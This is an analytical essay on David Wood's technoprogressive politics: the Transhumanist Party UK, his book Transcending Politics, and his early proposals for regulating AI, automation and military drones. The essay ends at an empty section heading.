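# David Wood's technoprogressive politics and his case for governing AI

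## Who is David Wood, and how did he try to put technoprogressive politics into practice?

David Wood is a British futurist who writes and campaigns about the politics of powerful new technology. He was an executive at Symbian, whose operating system ran many early smartphones, and later worked for the consultancy Accenture. In March 2008 he began organising the public meetings that became London Futurists, the discussion group he chairs. By his own count, he had run about 100 of them by March 2015. His political books include *Transcending Politics* (2018), in which he argues that powerful technology will do more harm than good unless politics improves, and *Sustainable Superabundance* (2019). In *Cutting back, in order to move forward better*, a 2023 post on his blog dw2, he gave his goal as "sustainable superabundance for all", by which he means a future where technology gives everyone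 the means to flourish without ruining the environment.

In January 2015 Wood helped found a think tank, Transpolitica, and a small political party, the Transhumanist Party UK, to pursue that goal. The party contested one parliamentary seat in its first year, changed its name twice, and lasted until Wood decided to close it in December 2023.

### Transhumanist, technoprogressive, technolibertarian

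Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic limits of the human body and mind. Before a talk in Brighton in 2017, Wood collected several definitions with different aims on dw2. The philosopher Max More wrote in 1990 of accelerating the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Transpolitica's 2015 definition also includes identifying and managing the risks of whatever comes next. Wood's gloss was "transhumanism for all", meaning that the benefits should reach anyone who wants them, whether or not they are rich or well connected.

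Transhumanists disagree about who should control the technology. Technoprogressives favour transformative technology provided that democratic institutions steer it and its benefits are widely shared. The extropians, an early and mostly free-market group of transhumanists, were using the word by 1999, but Wood's sense of it owes more to Dale Carrico, an American critical theorist. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, a 2005 essay, Carrico complained that there were familiar words for uncritical love and uncritical dread of technology, but none for close attention to both its promise and its dangers. He called this third position technoprogressivism. He thought technical change could free people as long as legitimate democratic bodies regulated it and distributed its costs, risks and benefits fairly. Without a fairer distribution, he did not count it as progress. He also held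 that democracy and fairness would not be enough without the science to support them. His first demands were a basic income, universal healthcare and a democratic world federation.

Carrico was then a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that the bioethicist James Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2004. Hughes had been calling a very similar outlook "democratic transhumanism", but "technoprogressive" gradually replaced that name. In November 2014 transhumanists meeting in Paris issued a Technoprogressive Declaration, which Hughes reprinted a decade later in IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*. The signatories held that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy. They wanted to build alliances with campaigners for workers, disabled people, reproductive rights and digital rights, and to show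 them technological possibilities they often ignored.

Technolibertarians also favour transformative technology, but with as little government and taxation as possible. They share many aims with technoprogressives, including much longer lives and quicker approval of new medicines, but the two groups disagree about markets. Technolibertarians believe that free markets bring more prosperity and personal freedom than any other system, and so best protect a person's right to enhance body and mind. Wood (2019), in *Feedback on what goals the UK should have in mind for 2035*, took the opposite view, with the environment as his main example. He argued that markets put the wrong price on externalities (effects that fall on people outside a transaction), and that research with no short-term business case goes without investment even when it is plainly needed. He concluded that society has to constrain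 and steer the market through democratic politics, though he did not think democratic politics was capable of doing this.

### Transpolitica

The British plan took shape at the end of 2014. In October Zoltan Istvan, an American writer, announced that he would run for US president for a newly conceived "Transhumanist Party". In December Amon Twyman, a New Zealand-born psychologist who had co-founded the UK Transhumanist Association ten years earlier, wrote for the IEET that he and Wood had agreed an outline plan for organised transhumanism in Britain and then in continental Europe. Twyman became leader of the new British party, and Wood took charge of the think tank.

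Transpolitica was meant to supply material to sympathetic politicians wherever they sat: in a Transhumanist Party, in some other new party, in one of the established ones, or in none. Its manifesto, though, started out as the party's. IEET's *A transhumanist manifesto for the UK?* (2015) reproduces a draft from 6 January 2015, with Wood as lead editor and a long list of contributors that includes the researchers Anders Sandberg and Ben Goertzel. Transpolitica (2015) kept the eight headings almost unchanged, turned "moonshot projects" into "regenerative projects", and addressed the whole thing to politicians of all parties. In brief, it asked for:

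1. Public projects on the scale of the Apollo programme, to take full advantage of accelerating technology.
2. A "longevity dividend" from longer healthy lives. A fifth of the public research money now going to specific diseases would go to research on ageing instead.
3. A new social contract for people whom automation leaves with no way to earn a living, perhaps a basic income or a negative income tax. The first step would be to repeat Canada's "Mincome" experiment of the 1970s in several places and for longer.
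4. Faster regulatory approval of innovations.
5. Digital tools for democratic decisions, limits on the influence of money over elections and lawmaking, and the repeal of laws that restrict speech because it gives personal offence.
6. Education that prepares people for a very different future, with nearly all university teaching online apart from laboratory work.
7. Transhumanist rights, above all "morphological freedom", the right to decide what happens to one's own body. This extended to easier access to cryonics, the freezing of people close to clinical death in the hope of later revival.
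8. Serious resources for reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

Some proposals on the list were more practical than others. A minister could have started the Mincome trials within a year or two. But the document's section on rights also looks forward to people sharing their conscious experiences through brain-to-computer interfaces, and it is hard to see what a politician in 2015 could have done to bring that about.

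Wood was frustrated that that spring's general election campaign touched on almost none of it. In April 2015 he wrote on dw2 that politicians were arguing about tax thresholds and migration figures instead of discussing the technologies that would matter most over the next two decades. He blamed inertia, the small number of politicians with any technical background and the lack of a specific vision for making progress. He also said that voters weren't asking for any of this, which was a more awkward problem for somebody starting a party.

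The think tank's later work was mostly events and books. It announced a conference for 3 December 2016 on "Real world policy changes for a radically better future", with fifteen speakers and Wood opening. Hughes was also planning practical policy work at the IEET, where he proposed a book of technoprogressive policy briefings that would draw on Transpolitica's material.

Wood's political books got shorter over time. *Anticipating Tomorrow's Politics* came out in March 2015, at the same event as the party's public launch. *Transcending Politics*, which Wood had first meant to call *Fixing Politics*, ran to about 142,000 words, and he learned from the responses that many readers would have preferred a simpler introduction. He provided one in *Sustainable Superabundance*, which was about 54,000 words. Next came Transpolitica's *RAFT 2035*, a short book made from the scripts of a video series,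 which he presented as a new start for a new decade. RAFT stands for a Roadmap towards Abundance, enabling Flourishing, via Transcendence. The name is also a metaphor, because Wood thought the years from 2020 to 2035 might be the most turbulent in history, as revolutions in nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science interacted.

With RAFT, Wood also changed his vocabulary. He played down the word "transhumanist" because it "tends to provoke many hostile reactions", and "technoprogressive" because it had negative connotations in at least some circles. At the start of 2019, by contrast, he had told Transpolitica's supporters that he would focus less on being a futurist and more on being a transhumanist, and he had subtitled *Sustainable Superabundance* "a universal transhumanist manifesto". The content changed much less than the labels, since the videos behind the RAFT chapters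 had been titled "Technoprogressive roadmap". By 2026, Wood had doubts about the word "transhumanist" that went beyond presentation.

### The Transhumanist Party UK

About half a dozen enthusiasts founded the party in January 2015, with Wood as treasurer, and it opened to members in March. Twyman (2015), in *Transhumanist Party membership open*, set out three principles. Policy should follow evidence and use technology. The party would be "bright green", using high technology to reduce and where possible reverse the damage people do to nature. Adults should be free to live as they liked, within a society that guaranteed everyone the essentials. Members, rather than the leadership, were to develop policy.

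There were 26 of them when Vice covered the launch at Birkbeck College in London. Twyman presented a plan to reach national prominence within 25 years, and warned the audience that living forever was not the way to connect with voters worried about their jobs or the environment. One supporter objected to having "libertarian mad dogs" represent transhumanism. Twyman was more diplomatic about the libertarians, but placed himself closer to social justice and said he sometimes called himself a socialist.

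A general election was due in May. The Electoral Commission, which registers British parties, was still vetting the party, and money was short, so Twyman planned to stand as an independent in Kingston. The party then decided instead to back Alexander Karran, a researcher with a recent doctorate in psychology, in his home city of Liverpool. It chose the constituency of Liverpool Walton because it was a safe Labour seat. Twyman (2015) explained in *TPUK 2015 Election Announcement* that the short-term aim was to spread the party's ideas, and that people in a seat with a foregone result could vote for a new party without worrying about wasting their vote.

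Karran, on the ballot as an independent, won 56 of 38,403 valid votes, or 0.1%, according to UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Liverpool, Walton on 7 May 2015*. The Labour winner had 31,222. Only one of the seven candidates did worse, with 23. The party was after publicity, and got some, so the count is not a fair test of the whole campaign, but it does suggest that very few voters wanted a transhumanist candidate.

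Two weeks after the vote, Wood still wrote that by the general election then due in 2020, every constituency might well have a Transhumanist Party candidate or an openly transhumanist candidate from another party. The Electoral Commission registered the party later in 2015. Vice's *Transhumanist Party UK* page lists a story about the party's campaign to exempt "smart drugs" from a coming ban on psychoactive substances.

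Wood reported on dw2 that by November 2016 the party had made little progress for six to nine months and its leader and deputy leader had just resigned. He traced the resignations to the drawbacks of starting a new party in Britain. Under first-past-the-post voting, only the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins a seat, so small parties rarely get any. A party also needs policies on a wide range of issues, including many on which people who agree about technology disagree. And there had been talk of needing up to 25 years to achieve full electoral success, which made little sense for people who expected technology to transform society well before then.

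As treasurer, Wood was legally responsible for deciding what to do next. He proposed to drop any expensive infrastructure, support sympathisers across the existing parties, and offer refunds to members and donors who had paid in the previous six months. But he kept the party's registration in case fielding candidates seemed sensible again.

He returned to the party in 2019, when it relaunched under new joint leaders. Instead of a five-year manifesto, it drew up 16 goals for Britain in 2035 and surveyed the public about them online. The most popular was a country with zero waste and no adverse impact on the environment, which 84% of respondents thought good as it stood. The more distinctively transhumanist goals were less popular. Cryonic suspension on the National Health Service got 32%, and one respondent commented only "Mad shit". The proposal most often called a bad idea (by 21%) was a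 "House of AI", a revising chamber of publicly owned AI systems that would work alongside Parliament. Wood published these as early results, and the percentages are all consistent with a sample of just 19 people. Still, the pattern matches Twyman's warning at the launch.

The party struggled to keep leaders. In April 2020, when Wood chaired its board, it was advertising for a new one, according to Live Forever Club's *Could you lead the Transhumanist Party UK?* Wood led the party twice. During his second period as leader, he renamed it Transhumanist UK and then Future Surge, for much the same reason that he had changed the wording of RAFT. The party's statement in Live Forever Club's *Future Surge* explains that the last name was meant to reach people whom the word "transhumanist" might put off at first, in the run-up to the 2024 elections. Transpolitica later described Future Surge as the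 most active group working towards Transpolitica's goals, so by then the think tank relied on the party at least as much as the party relied on it.

At a conference in Madrid in 2021, Wood also talked about running for Mayor of London in May 2024, mainly for the publicity. He gave up the idea because running would have been a huge and expensive undertaking, at odds with his other work, and because he wasn't good at that kind of campaigning.

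In December 2023 he announced on dw2 that he was closing Future Surge. His argument was largely the one from 2016. He now accepted that under first-past-the-post, a pressure group does better to find allies inside the existing parties, naming the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish Nationalists as places to look. Such a group can stick to the few ideas its members share and doesn't need a policy on everything else. For years Wood had wanted to educate established politicians and build a disruptive new party at once, and he admitted that he had repeatedly put off choosing between them.

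Wood wrote that he would stop collecting subscriptions and move parts of the party's website to an archive, probably on Transpolitica. He was also looking for someone to take over H+Pedia, an online encyclopaedia of transhumanism with 4,915 pages, which the party had paid to host. He said he would formally deregister the party, because staying on the Electoral Commission's register costs money and requires regular paperwork. It is unclear whether he did.

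## Why does Transcending Politics say that better technology needs better politics?

Wood published *Transcending Politics* in February 2018 through Delta Wisdom, his own consultancy and publishing firm. On Transpolitica's page for the book, he highlights two claims from the opening chapter, that the journey to a healthier society inevitably involves politics and that it inevitably involves transhumanism. The first is for technologists who would rather avoid politics, while the second, which is much harder to defend, is for everyone else.

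Most of the 14 chapters deal with a particular problem, such as automation, surveillance, ill health, climate change or financial crashes. The health chapter has a section called "Technology is not enough", and the energy chapter has one called "Technology is not enough (again)". In a draft of the finance chapter, which appears in Transpolitica's *New complete book awaiting reader reviews* (2019), Wood wrote that innovation alone would not free society from the risk of financial meltdown, and that removing the risk would take better politics.

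### Limits that leave people freer

In the opening of chapter 1, Transpolitica's *Vision and roadmap*, Wood tells technologists and entrepreneurs that they can't opt out of politics, though many of them find it ugly and unproductive and would rather build things. He defines politics very broadly, as people collectively deciding what constraints to put on each other's freedom. On that definition, an engineer whose product changes how other people live is already involved. He adds that technology and business are unintentionally making politics worse, and that the damage will reach everyone, including people who ignored the problem.

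Fear is part of Wood's explanation. In the opening of chapter 3, Transpolitica's *Fear and outrage*, he accepts Steven Pinker and Yuval Noah Harari's argument that war, famine and plague have all receded. But he says that frightened people become indignant and resentful and cling to a single insight whatever happens, so politics can get worse even as life becomes safer.

If politics consists of constraints, a libertarian will want as little of it as possible. Wood answered this in *Transhumanist alternatives to contempt and fear*, a 2020 post on dw2 that restates much of the book's case. He argued that "liberty means liberty" is too simple for two reasons. First, there are several kinds of freedom, including freedom from want and from fear, and loosening one constraint can tighten another. Second, what one person does with their freedom affects how much freedom others have.

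One of Wood's examples is publishing ways to make a pathogen deadlier. Suppose a biologist finds such a method and wants to publish it to impress other biologists. If nothing prevents publication, every reader learns the method. Nearly all of them will do nothing with it, but if one uses it to start an outbreak, some people will die and many more will lose the freedom to work, travel or meet, as readers in June 2020 knew from experience. A rule against publishing takes a small freedom from a few people and protects much larger ones for almost everybody. Wood concludes that liberty comes from wise social coordination, and that it is a mistake to see liberty mainly as a defence against coordination.

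This argument works against somebody who rejects all constraints, but most technolibertarians don't. They could accept a ban on helping mass murderers and still want a very small state. A harder case on Wood's list is the person who grabs whatever they can in the marketplace and leaves others short of goods and opportunities. The two camps disagree about whether that takes away anyone's liberty, and the pathogen example doesn't help settle it. Even the pathogen rule has a drawback that Wood leaves out, because the same details might help someone design a vaccine. He shows that some constraints are worth having, but choosing the right ones is a separate problem, and he goes on to ask who the "we" making the choice would be.

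### Complexes

His worry is that the choice will fall to what he calls complexes, self-interested alliances strong enough to bend public decisions their way. The word comes from President Eisenhower's farewell speech of January 1961, which warned Americans about the "military-industrial complex". Wood's 2020 post adds five more:

- a carbon energy complex, which profits from fossil fuels and plays down the risks to the climate
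- a financial complex, which sells products designed to escape regulators and relies on governments to rescue the banks
- an information technology complex, which collects data on people and can use it to watch and manipulate them
- a medical complex, which earns more from long, expensive treatment than from prevention or a quick cure
- a political complex, which wants above all to stay in power, and often undermines the press, the courts and the opposition to do so.

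Wood wants the public to be able to see how these groups operate. People with conflicts of interest would have to disclose them, and anyone who suppressed or distorted important information would lose privileges. Governments would judge activities by their full costs and benefits, including externalities, instead of by short-term profit. Leaders would face regular democratic review.

These measures are sensible, but somebody has to impose them. A financial complex that can secure a bailout can probably also weaken a disclosure rule, and a political complex will have improperly influenced the courts and newspapers that were supposed to expose it. Wood sees part of this difficulty, since he says that advocacy alone can't control a complex. He proposes adding technology that makes scrutiny easier. In chapter 1 he lists ten kinds of system, including online fact-checking, simulations that let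 politicians test a policy before adopting it, monitoring of whether regulations have worked, and "bridging systems" that help opponents find values they share.

Cheap scrutiny would help campaigners who have little money. But Wood acknowledges in Transpolitica's *Towards abundant democracy*, the opening of a chapter in *Sustainable Superabundance*, that technology also gives self-serving leaders more power to stick with bad decisions. He adds that social media companies, in pursuit of attention, promote posts that provoke emotion rather than careful thought. He says the outcome depends on how wisely people manage the technology.

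### Does human nature have to change?

Much depends on how wise people are, and Wood doesn't think they are wise enough. He lists eight failings in extracts from chapter 12, which he posted on dw2 on the same page as *Transcending left and right?* (2018). They include overconfidence, confirmation bias, prejudice in favour of one's own group, herd mentality and a readiness to abuse power. He suggests that many of these helped our ancestors survive in small, simple societies. In a connected world with powerful tools, one person's mistake can do harm on a global scale. Greater intelligence is no protection, because a clever person with bad motives is better at deceiving others. Some critics value human quirks as a source of creativity and fun, but Wood replies that these failings are dangerous weaknesses and that "quirks" is the wrong word.

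The opening of the chapter, Transpolitica's *Humans and superhumans*, puts the question directly. Could politics improve significantly over the next dozen years without a significant improvement in human nature first? Wood sets out four possible answers:

1. Nobody should try to improve human nature, because the attempt leads to hell.
2. Politics can get better without any change in human nature.
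3. Improving human nature will be fairly easy, so people should get started.
4. Improving it will be difficult but is highly desirable, so people should think through the possible scenarios with an open mind and then choose.

In a June 2019 post on dw2, Wood said he held the fourth view. Strictly speaking, that view doesn't answer the question, because better people might be highly desirable even if politics could improve a great deal without them. Wood went further in the same post, a review of *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* by the British journalist Aaron Bastani. Bastani expects pride, greed and envy to last as long as humans do, and wants politics to manage the resulting discord. Wood thought the abundant society Bastani describes would be impossible, or at least unlikely, unless people set out to change human nature.

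Wood calls the means of doing this "cognotech". It covers smart drugs, gentle electromagnetic stimulation of the brain, and changes to genes or gut microbes. Virtual reality could show people where their present behaviour is leading and let them rehearse a different attitude. Software assistants could monitor what people do and offer advice at the right moment, as a good friend might. He also expects technology to improve older methods such as education, meditation and yoga.

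There is little evidence that any of these tools reliably improves character. In the chapter 12 extracts, Wood cites no study in which one of them made people less tribal or less likely to abuse power. He mentions that the US military has trialled brain stimulation, but not what the trials found. His own point about intelligence implies that the tools would have to change what people want, because a drug that sharpens concentration could just as well make a demagogue more effective. The software assistant comes closest to doing that, but it would also suit the information technology complex, which already has the data and the motive to manipulate its users.

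Wood knows that Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot also tried to create a new kind of human being. He distinguishes his project from theirs by its method, which would involve open review, experiments, frequent feedback and as much diversity as possible. Hard constraints would apply only to matters that were "particularly central". These commitments would make it easier to notice a mistake and stop, but they require a government that already listens to criticism, and Wood complains that present governments often don't. He doesn't list consent, although Transpolitica's 2015 manifesto did include the right to decide what happens to one's own body.

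Other critics think he has things backwards. People who live with inequality, insecurity and constant advertising are likely to be angry and closed-minded, so on this view society should improve their circumstances before asking them to improve themselves. Wood replies that influence runs both ways. A harsh environment brutalises some people, while others in the same situation stay cheerful and constructive. He describes a feedback cycle:

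1. With help from technology, more people strengthen their better tendencies and restrain the worse ones.
2. Some of them then make wiser policy decisions, which improve social conditions.
3. Better conditions make it easier for a larger number of people to change.

Wood is surely right that character and circumstances affect each other, but that doesn't show which to improve first. The critics could start the same cycle with a better safety net and fairer work, which governments already know how to provide, while Wood starts it with the least proven component. The cycle can also run in reverse, with worse conditions making citizens angrier and policy worse, which is roughly what he thinks was happening when he wrote the book.

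### Superdemocracy

Transhumanists often sum up their aims as three "supers": superlongevity, superintelligence and superwellbeing. Wood adds a fourth, superdemocracy. In Transpolitica's *There's more to democracy than voting* (2019), he quotes the definition from chapter 1, "the active involvement of the entire population", in making decisions and in the full benefits of transhumanism. He also quotes an agreement from a 2017 transhumanist conference in Brussels, which called for a democracy that raises and acts on the community's best insights instead of its loudest or richest voices.

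Involving everyone and acting on the best insights are different aims, and they can conflict. In a draft of chapter 10, Wood tries to combine them through 15 principles for making decisions. Transpolitica's *Democracy and inclusion*, the final version of the chapter's opening, has 17. Under the draft principles, people would give their reasons in public, vote on their own judgement instead of a party line, and prefer policies they could later reverse. They would exchange views until they found the opinion the group could best agree on, which may be quite different from the average of their separate opinions. Everyone would take part and nobody would have special status, so the process would follow both democracy and the scientific method. The comparison with science is limited, because an experiment can show whether a drug works but not how much risk a free society should let people take.

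Wood used Brexit as a practical example. He argued that a second referendum could heal the country even if the result was again 52% to 48%, provided that the arguments were better and the losers felt they had lost fairly. Under his proposal, each side would say in advance what would change its mind. Wood thought the strongest case for leaving would have been proof that the eurozone's weaknesses would cause financial chaos that Britain could best escape from outside the EU. Britain never held a second referendum, so his claim was not tested, but if one side had found much more compelling arguments, the result would probably have shifted.

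Samantha Atkins, an early reader of *Sustainable Superabundance*, objected that superdemocracy had no clear limits, that it depended on much wiser people whom nobody knew how to produce, and that innovators would stagnate while they waited for permission. Atkins added that even among transhumanists, only about 70% might agree that ending ageing would be good.

Wood answered that he wanted appropriate government, not necessarily larger government. He would let groups with unusual enhancements run their own affairs until their activities affected other people. That is a real concession, though genetic modification and brain enhancement would affect other people fairly soon. On the shortage of wise people, he said opponents can agree to a surprising degree in a friendlier setting. This may well be true, but it comes close to saying that politics can improve with people as they are. He also predicted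 that the 2020s could become "the decade of transhumanism", though within about a year he was playing down the word.

### Left, right and up

Wood hoped that technology would give politics better things to argue about than left and right. The idea goes back to the futurist F.M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030. In *Up-Wingers* (1973), Esfandiary described "up-wingers" who would accept no limit as permanent. He complained that left and right both accepted the basic human predicament and only tried to make life more bearable within it.

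In an extract from chapter 1, Wood agrees that whether to embrace radical enhancement matters more than the old division. But he says that choosing "up" leaves many other decisions unresolved, since up-wingers still divide into technolibertarians and technoprogressives. He leans towards the technoprogressives, but he thinks both camps recognise important truths and wants policies that respect both sets. He calls for "appropriate government and appropriate taxation". The phrase doesn't specify how much of either, so hardly anyone could oppose it.

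Alexander Thomas of the University of East London is much more hostile to up-wing thinking. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), Thomas argues that up-wingers have traditionally treated technology as a way out of political and ethical conflict. In Thomas's view, they avoid questions about power and justice in the present because they imagine a future without limits, and this makes their ideas useful to authoritarians and billionaires. The paper doesn't name Wood and mentions James Hughes's techno-progressive wing only in passing. It concentrates on figures such as Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk. Thomas's earlier book, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), credits the techno-progressives with paying more attention to society.

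The charge that Wood escapes from politics is mostly wrong. He had already said in 2018 that going "up" doesn't settle the disputes between left and right, and he spent most of a long book on institutions. Two of Thomas's other points are more of a problem for him. Thomas quotes the scholars Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, who say that transhumanists see re-engineered biology, rather than better institutions, as the main route to human flourishing. Wood wants both, but the publisher's blurb for *Transcending Politics* promises that transhumanism can fix broken politics "comprehensively". Thomas also warns that anti-democratic projects benefit when people describe humans as too stupid to trust with the future. Wood's list of human failings could serve that purpose, even though he draws the opposite conclusion and wants everyone involved, which means relying on people whose weaknesses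 he calls dangerous until his tools work.

Most of the early response to the book came from people who already sympathised with it. The advance praise on Transpolitica's site includes endorsements from Andrew Vladimirov, a security specialist whom Wood had thanked for extensive comments on the drafts, and from officers of transhumanist and longevity organisations. Steve Fuller, a sociologist and an up-winger whom Thomas criticises by name, wrote that most transhumanists want to replace politics or avoid it, and that Wood was unusual in confronting it directly. The press coverage was friendly too. Mike Brown's profile for Inverse, *This Smartphone Pioneer Is Fighting to Create a Transhumanist Superdemocracy*, consists mainly of Wood explaining his ideas. In *Futurist David Wood on Transcending Politics*, Danaylov (2018) introduced an interview of more than two hours with Wood, a returning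 guest. Independent reviews seem to be scarce.

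## How did Wood first propose to regulate AI and other disruptive technologies?

In 2015 Wood's main complaint about regulators was that they were too slow. In its manifesto, Transpolitica (2015) asked politicians to replace the precautionary principle with the proactionary principle. Under the precautionary principle, regulators hold back a new technology until they can rule out serious harm, whereas the proactionary principle has them weigh the risks of both acting and not acting, with no bias towards the status quo.

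In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 10,000 people a year. Early trials suggest that a new drug would save half of them, but the trials are too small to rule out fatal liver damage in some patients. A larger trial would take three years. A precautionary regulator would wait for the results, while a proactionary one would also consider the 15,000 deaths the drug might prevent in the meantime, and could license it at once for the sickest patients while doctors watched for liver damage.

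Transpolitica argued that trying to avoid every risk creates other risks. Its main evidence was that drug development had become slower and more expensive, partly because of regulation. It wanted faster approval for new medicines, shorter patents in some industries, and an end to "any arbitrary legal distinction" between treating illness and enhancing healthy people. Regulators would probably still treat the two differently, because a dying patient may reasonably accept worse side effects than a healthy person who wants a better memory.

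The proactionary principle suits the drug because its harm is limited and doctors can stop prescribing it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to match people across all thinking tasks, may cause unlimited harm and may be impossible to withdraw. Transpolitica listed AGI and nanotechnology as technologies that could bring extraordinary benefits or threaten humanity's survival. It believed that "sustained human innovation can mitigate all these risks, once they are fully understood". It called for serious spending on the problem and expected the solutions to combine new technology, economic measures such as a carbon tax, and binding treaties.

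The condition "once they are fully understood" is a problem because people may not understand a new kind of AI until it has done serious damage, and the manifesto has no rule for what developers may do before then. A balanced assessment that included the chance of extinction could still support stopping, as Wood's own did years later, but in 2015 Transpolitica didn't propose holding back any kind of AI.

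Wood explained the manifesto in a longer essay, which Transpolitica (2015) published online that April. He thought technology could bring bigger improvements in the next ten years than in any earlier decade if it had enough funding, focus and regulatory support. In effect, he asked politicians to support the development of new technology, spread its benefits to everyone, and watch for disastrous accidents. He expected some readers to distrust government with the first of these, and answered them by citing Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of technological revolutions. Perez divides each revolution since 1771 into two periods. In the first, markets determine the winners while the new infrastructure is built. In the second, society gets the full benefit, which regulation and policies that widen markets have helped bring about in every case so far.

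### Fingers and thumbs

Chapter 9 of *Transcending Politics*, "Markets and fundamentalists", deals with two opposite mistakes about markets. In a draft of its opening, in Transpolitica's *Tools for better politics*, Wood describes market fundamentalists as believing that free markets are always the best way to allocate resources. A taxi firm that raises its fares at busy times will attract more drivers and put off passengers who can wait, so on this view no official needs to set the fare. Anti-market fundamentalists think markets do so much harm that society should dismantle them before developing AI or genetic engineering. Otherwise, they say, the new technologies will probably become tools of oppression.

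Wood rejects both positions and defends a mixed economy, in which government steers markets and does what they can't. In his 2019 dw2 review of Aaron Bastani's book, he agreed with the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson that the mixed economy was the most important social innovation of the 20th century. They compare it to a hand, which needs both nimble fingers (markets) and a powerful but clumsy thumb (government). Among other things, governments protect buyers from sellers who know more than they do, and stop monopolists from exploiting their position.

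The review cites Bastani's discussion of the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people after flammable cladding helped the flames spread. Bastani treats the fire as a consequence of "self-regulation". Wood agreed that the public needs to understand better how free markets fail and what well-designed rules can do.

Competition can sometimes discourage companies from behaving well. In the book, which Wood mentioned on the same page of his blog as *Five scenarios to unwind the lockdown. Are there more?* (2020), he gives the example of child employment. A mill owner who would rather not hire children may lose business to one who does, so a law that binds both makes it easier for the first to avoid hiring them. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies that would like to be careful but fear losing to a faster rival.

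The book also has a section on regulations that cripple innovation. Wood repeated the concern in *RAFT 2035*, a short book from 2020, warning that regulations, taxes and subsidies can easily become counterproductive and end up serving vested interests. His remedy, in the overview on Transpolitica, was to keep politics lean, agile, open and well informed.

### Automation and the exchange with Jon Cruddas

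Wood wanted automation to go ahead while government changed how people get an income. In the opening of chapter 4, Transpolitica's *Work and purpose*, he looks forward to the end of tedious or dangerous work. In *The Alternative UK Manifestos*, Wood (2017) asked politicians before that year's general election to aim for "near full unemployment", so that people would live to flourish rather than to work.

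Wood didn't expect retraining to be enough. People who lost their jobs to earlier machines could usually learn a new occupation, but in *Automation and work*, Wood (2020) argued that this gets harder as AI approaches AGI, because software may soon take over the new job as well. He also noted that society already makes large exceptions to the idea that everyone must earn a living, since it pays for pensions, schooling and healthcare whether or not the recipient has a job. A citizen's income, which has its own section in *Transcending Politics*, would be a much bigger exception. In his 2015 essay, Wood hoped to fund this and his other projects by closing tax loopholes, taxing pollution, diverting military budgets, and saving money through automation and better health, though he didn't put a figure on any of these.

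Jon Cruddas, a Labour MP, doubted that the state could afford a basic income. In a 2018 article for UnHerd, *The inhuman politics of artificial intelligence*, he cited estimates that AI and related technologies could replace between 22% and 40% of British jobs over two decades. He warned that political campaigns had already misused data analytics, and that advertisers were testing software that judges facial expressions. The House of Lords had recently recommended ethics training for developers, diverse workforces and retraining for workers who lost their jobs, and Cruddas called these proposals "shockingly weak". But he thought a basic income would leave the state with "a phenomenal welfare burden, alongside a shrinking tax take". This objection is serious because, if automation shifts income from wages to the profits of companies that can move abroad, governments may find it harder to raise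 money just as more people need it.

Cruddas was also suspicious of transhumanists who advise on the risks of AI. He thought Nick Bostrom had a conflict of interest, because Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

Wood, in *AI should herald not an inhuman politics, but a “prohuman” politics*, agreed with much of this, sharing Cruddas's worry about jobs and sympathising with his verdict on the Lords. But he said Cruddas had confused transhumanism with libertarianism and with "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve every problem. He noted that four of the eight clauses of the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's nearest equivalent to an official creed, concern the serious risks of new technology and an inclusive approach to them. He proposed making basic income cheaper. Governments would introduce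 it gradually while 3D printing, synthetic biology, regenerative medicine and nanoscale manufacturing drove down the cost of a good life, including housing and healthcare.

This would make a basic income easier to fund, since it could be half as large if the cost of living fell by half. But living costs would have to fall about as fast as jobs disappear, and Wood gives no reason to expect that. The price of a British home also depends heavily on land, and printing homes doesn't create more of it. Wood's defence of Bostrom is only partly convincing, because high hopes for a technology can lead someone to underestimate its dangers even if they sincerely worry about it.

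Wood's reply also contains no rule for AI systems themselves. He refers readers to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and to his own book for specific policies, and his one worked example is about the cost of living. He does not answer Cruddas's examples of manipulative campaigning and face-reading advertisements, although these were closer to what a government could have regulated in 2018.

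### Insecure devices, weapons and superintelligence

Wood deals with problems of that kind in chapter 5 of the book. The chapter, Transpolitica's *Surveillance and security*, opens with baby monitors that connect to the internet. Strangers have hacked some of them to watch children and even speak to them. In 2016 New York City's consumer affairs commissioner told parents to secure their devices and called on manufacturers to make security a priority.

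Software security is a good case for the mixed economy, because a parent in a shop can compare prices but has no practical way to compare the security of two pieces of software, so a careful manufacturer gets little reward for its extra work. Chapter 5 includes a section on taking control of surveillance and security. In his 2017 election list, Wood asked politicians to anticipate and prevent harm from surveillance by companies and governments, from insecure online infrastructure and from biased algorithms, but he left them to decide how.

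The chapter also covers military AI. Wood states his own view most clearly in a passage from *RAFT 2035*, quoted on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, about swarms of small drones that can change formation faster than people can react. He expected commanders to face growing pressure to hand control to software at critical moments. An officer who used to approve every target might begin to approve them in groups, then merely watch and keep a veto, and finally have too little time to use it. Each step might look reasonable by itself, but Wood warned that together they add up to a very dangerous change, because the software may have unforeseen flaws.

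That argument is stronger than most of what he wrote about AI in these years because it explains how careful people could arrive at a result none of them would have chosen. His remedy was trustworthy international monitoring. *International conflict* (Wood, 2020) set the goal of reducing the risks of military conflict between countries by at least 90% by 2035. Monitoring would be difficult because, although inspectors can count missiles, a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't.

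*Transcending Politics* has separate sections on controlling superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and on making AI "truly beneficial". Wood opens chapter 4 by saying that the idea that robots could run amok and kill everyone later this century is less absurd than readers might think, because software has a history of going wrong and very complex software could go very wrong.

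Yet superintelligence is missing from his shorter lists of priorities. The seven items on the 2017 election list mention AI only in connection with jobs and biased algorithms. None of the 15 goals in *RAFT 2035* is to keep advanced AI under control, while one is to give AI a formal role in Parliament through the "House of AI". In *Politics and AI*, Wood (2020) did warn that people trust such systems too much, and that they may lose the ability to make moral decisions if they hand over enough of them to a machine.

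### Who would regulate, and when?

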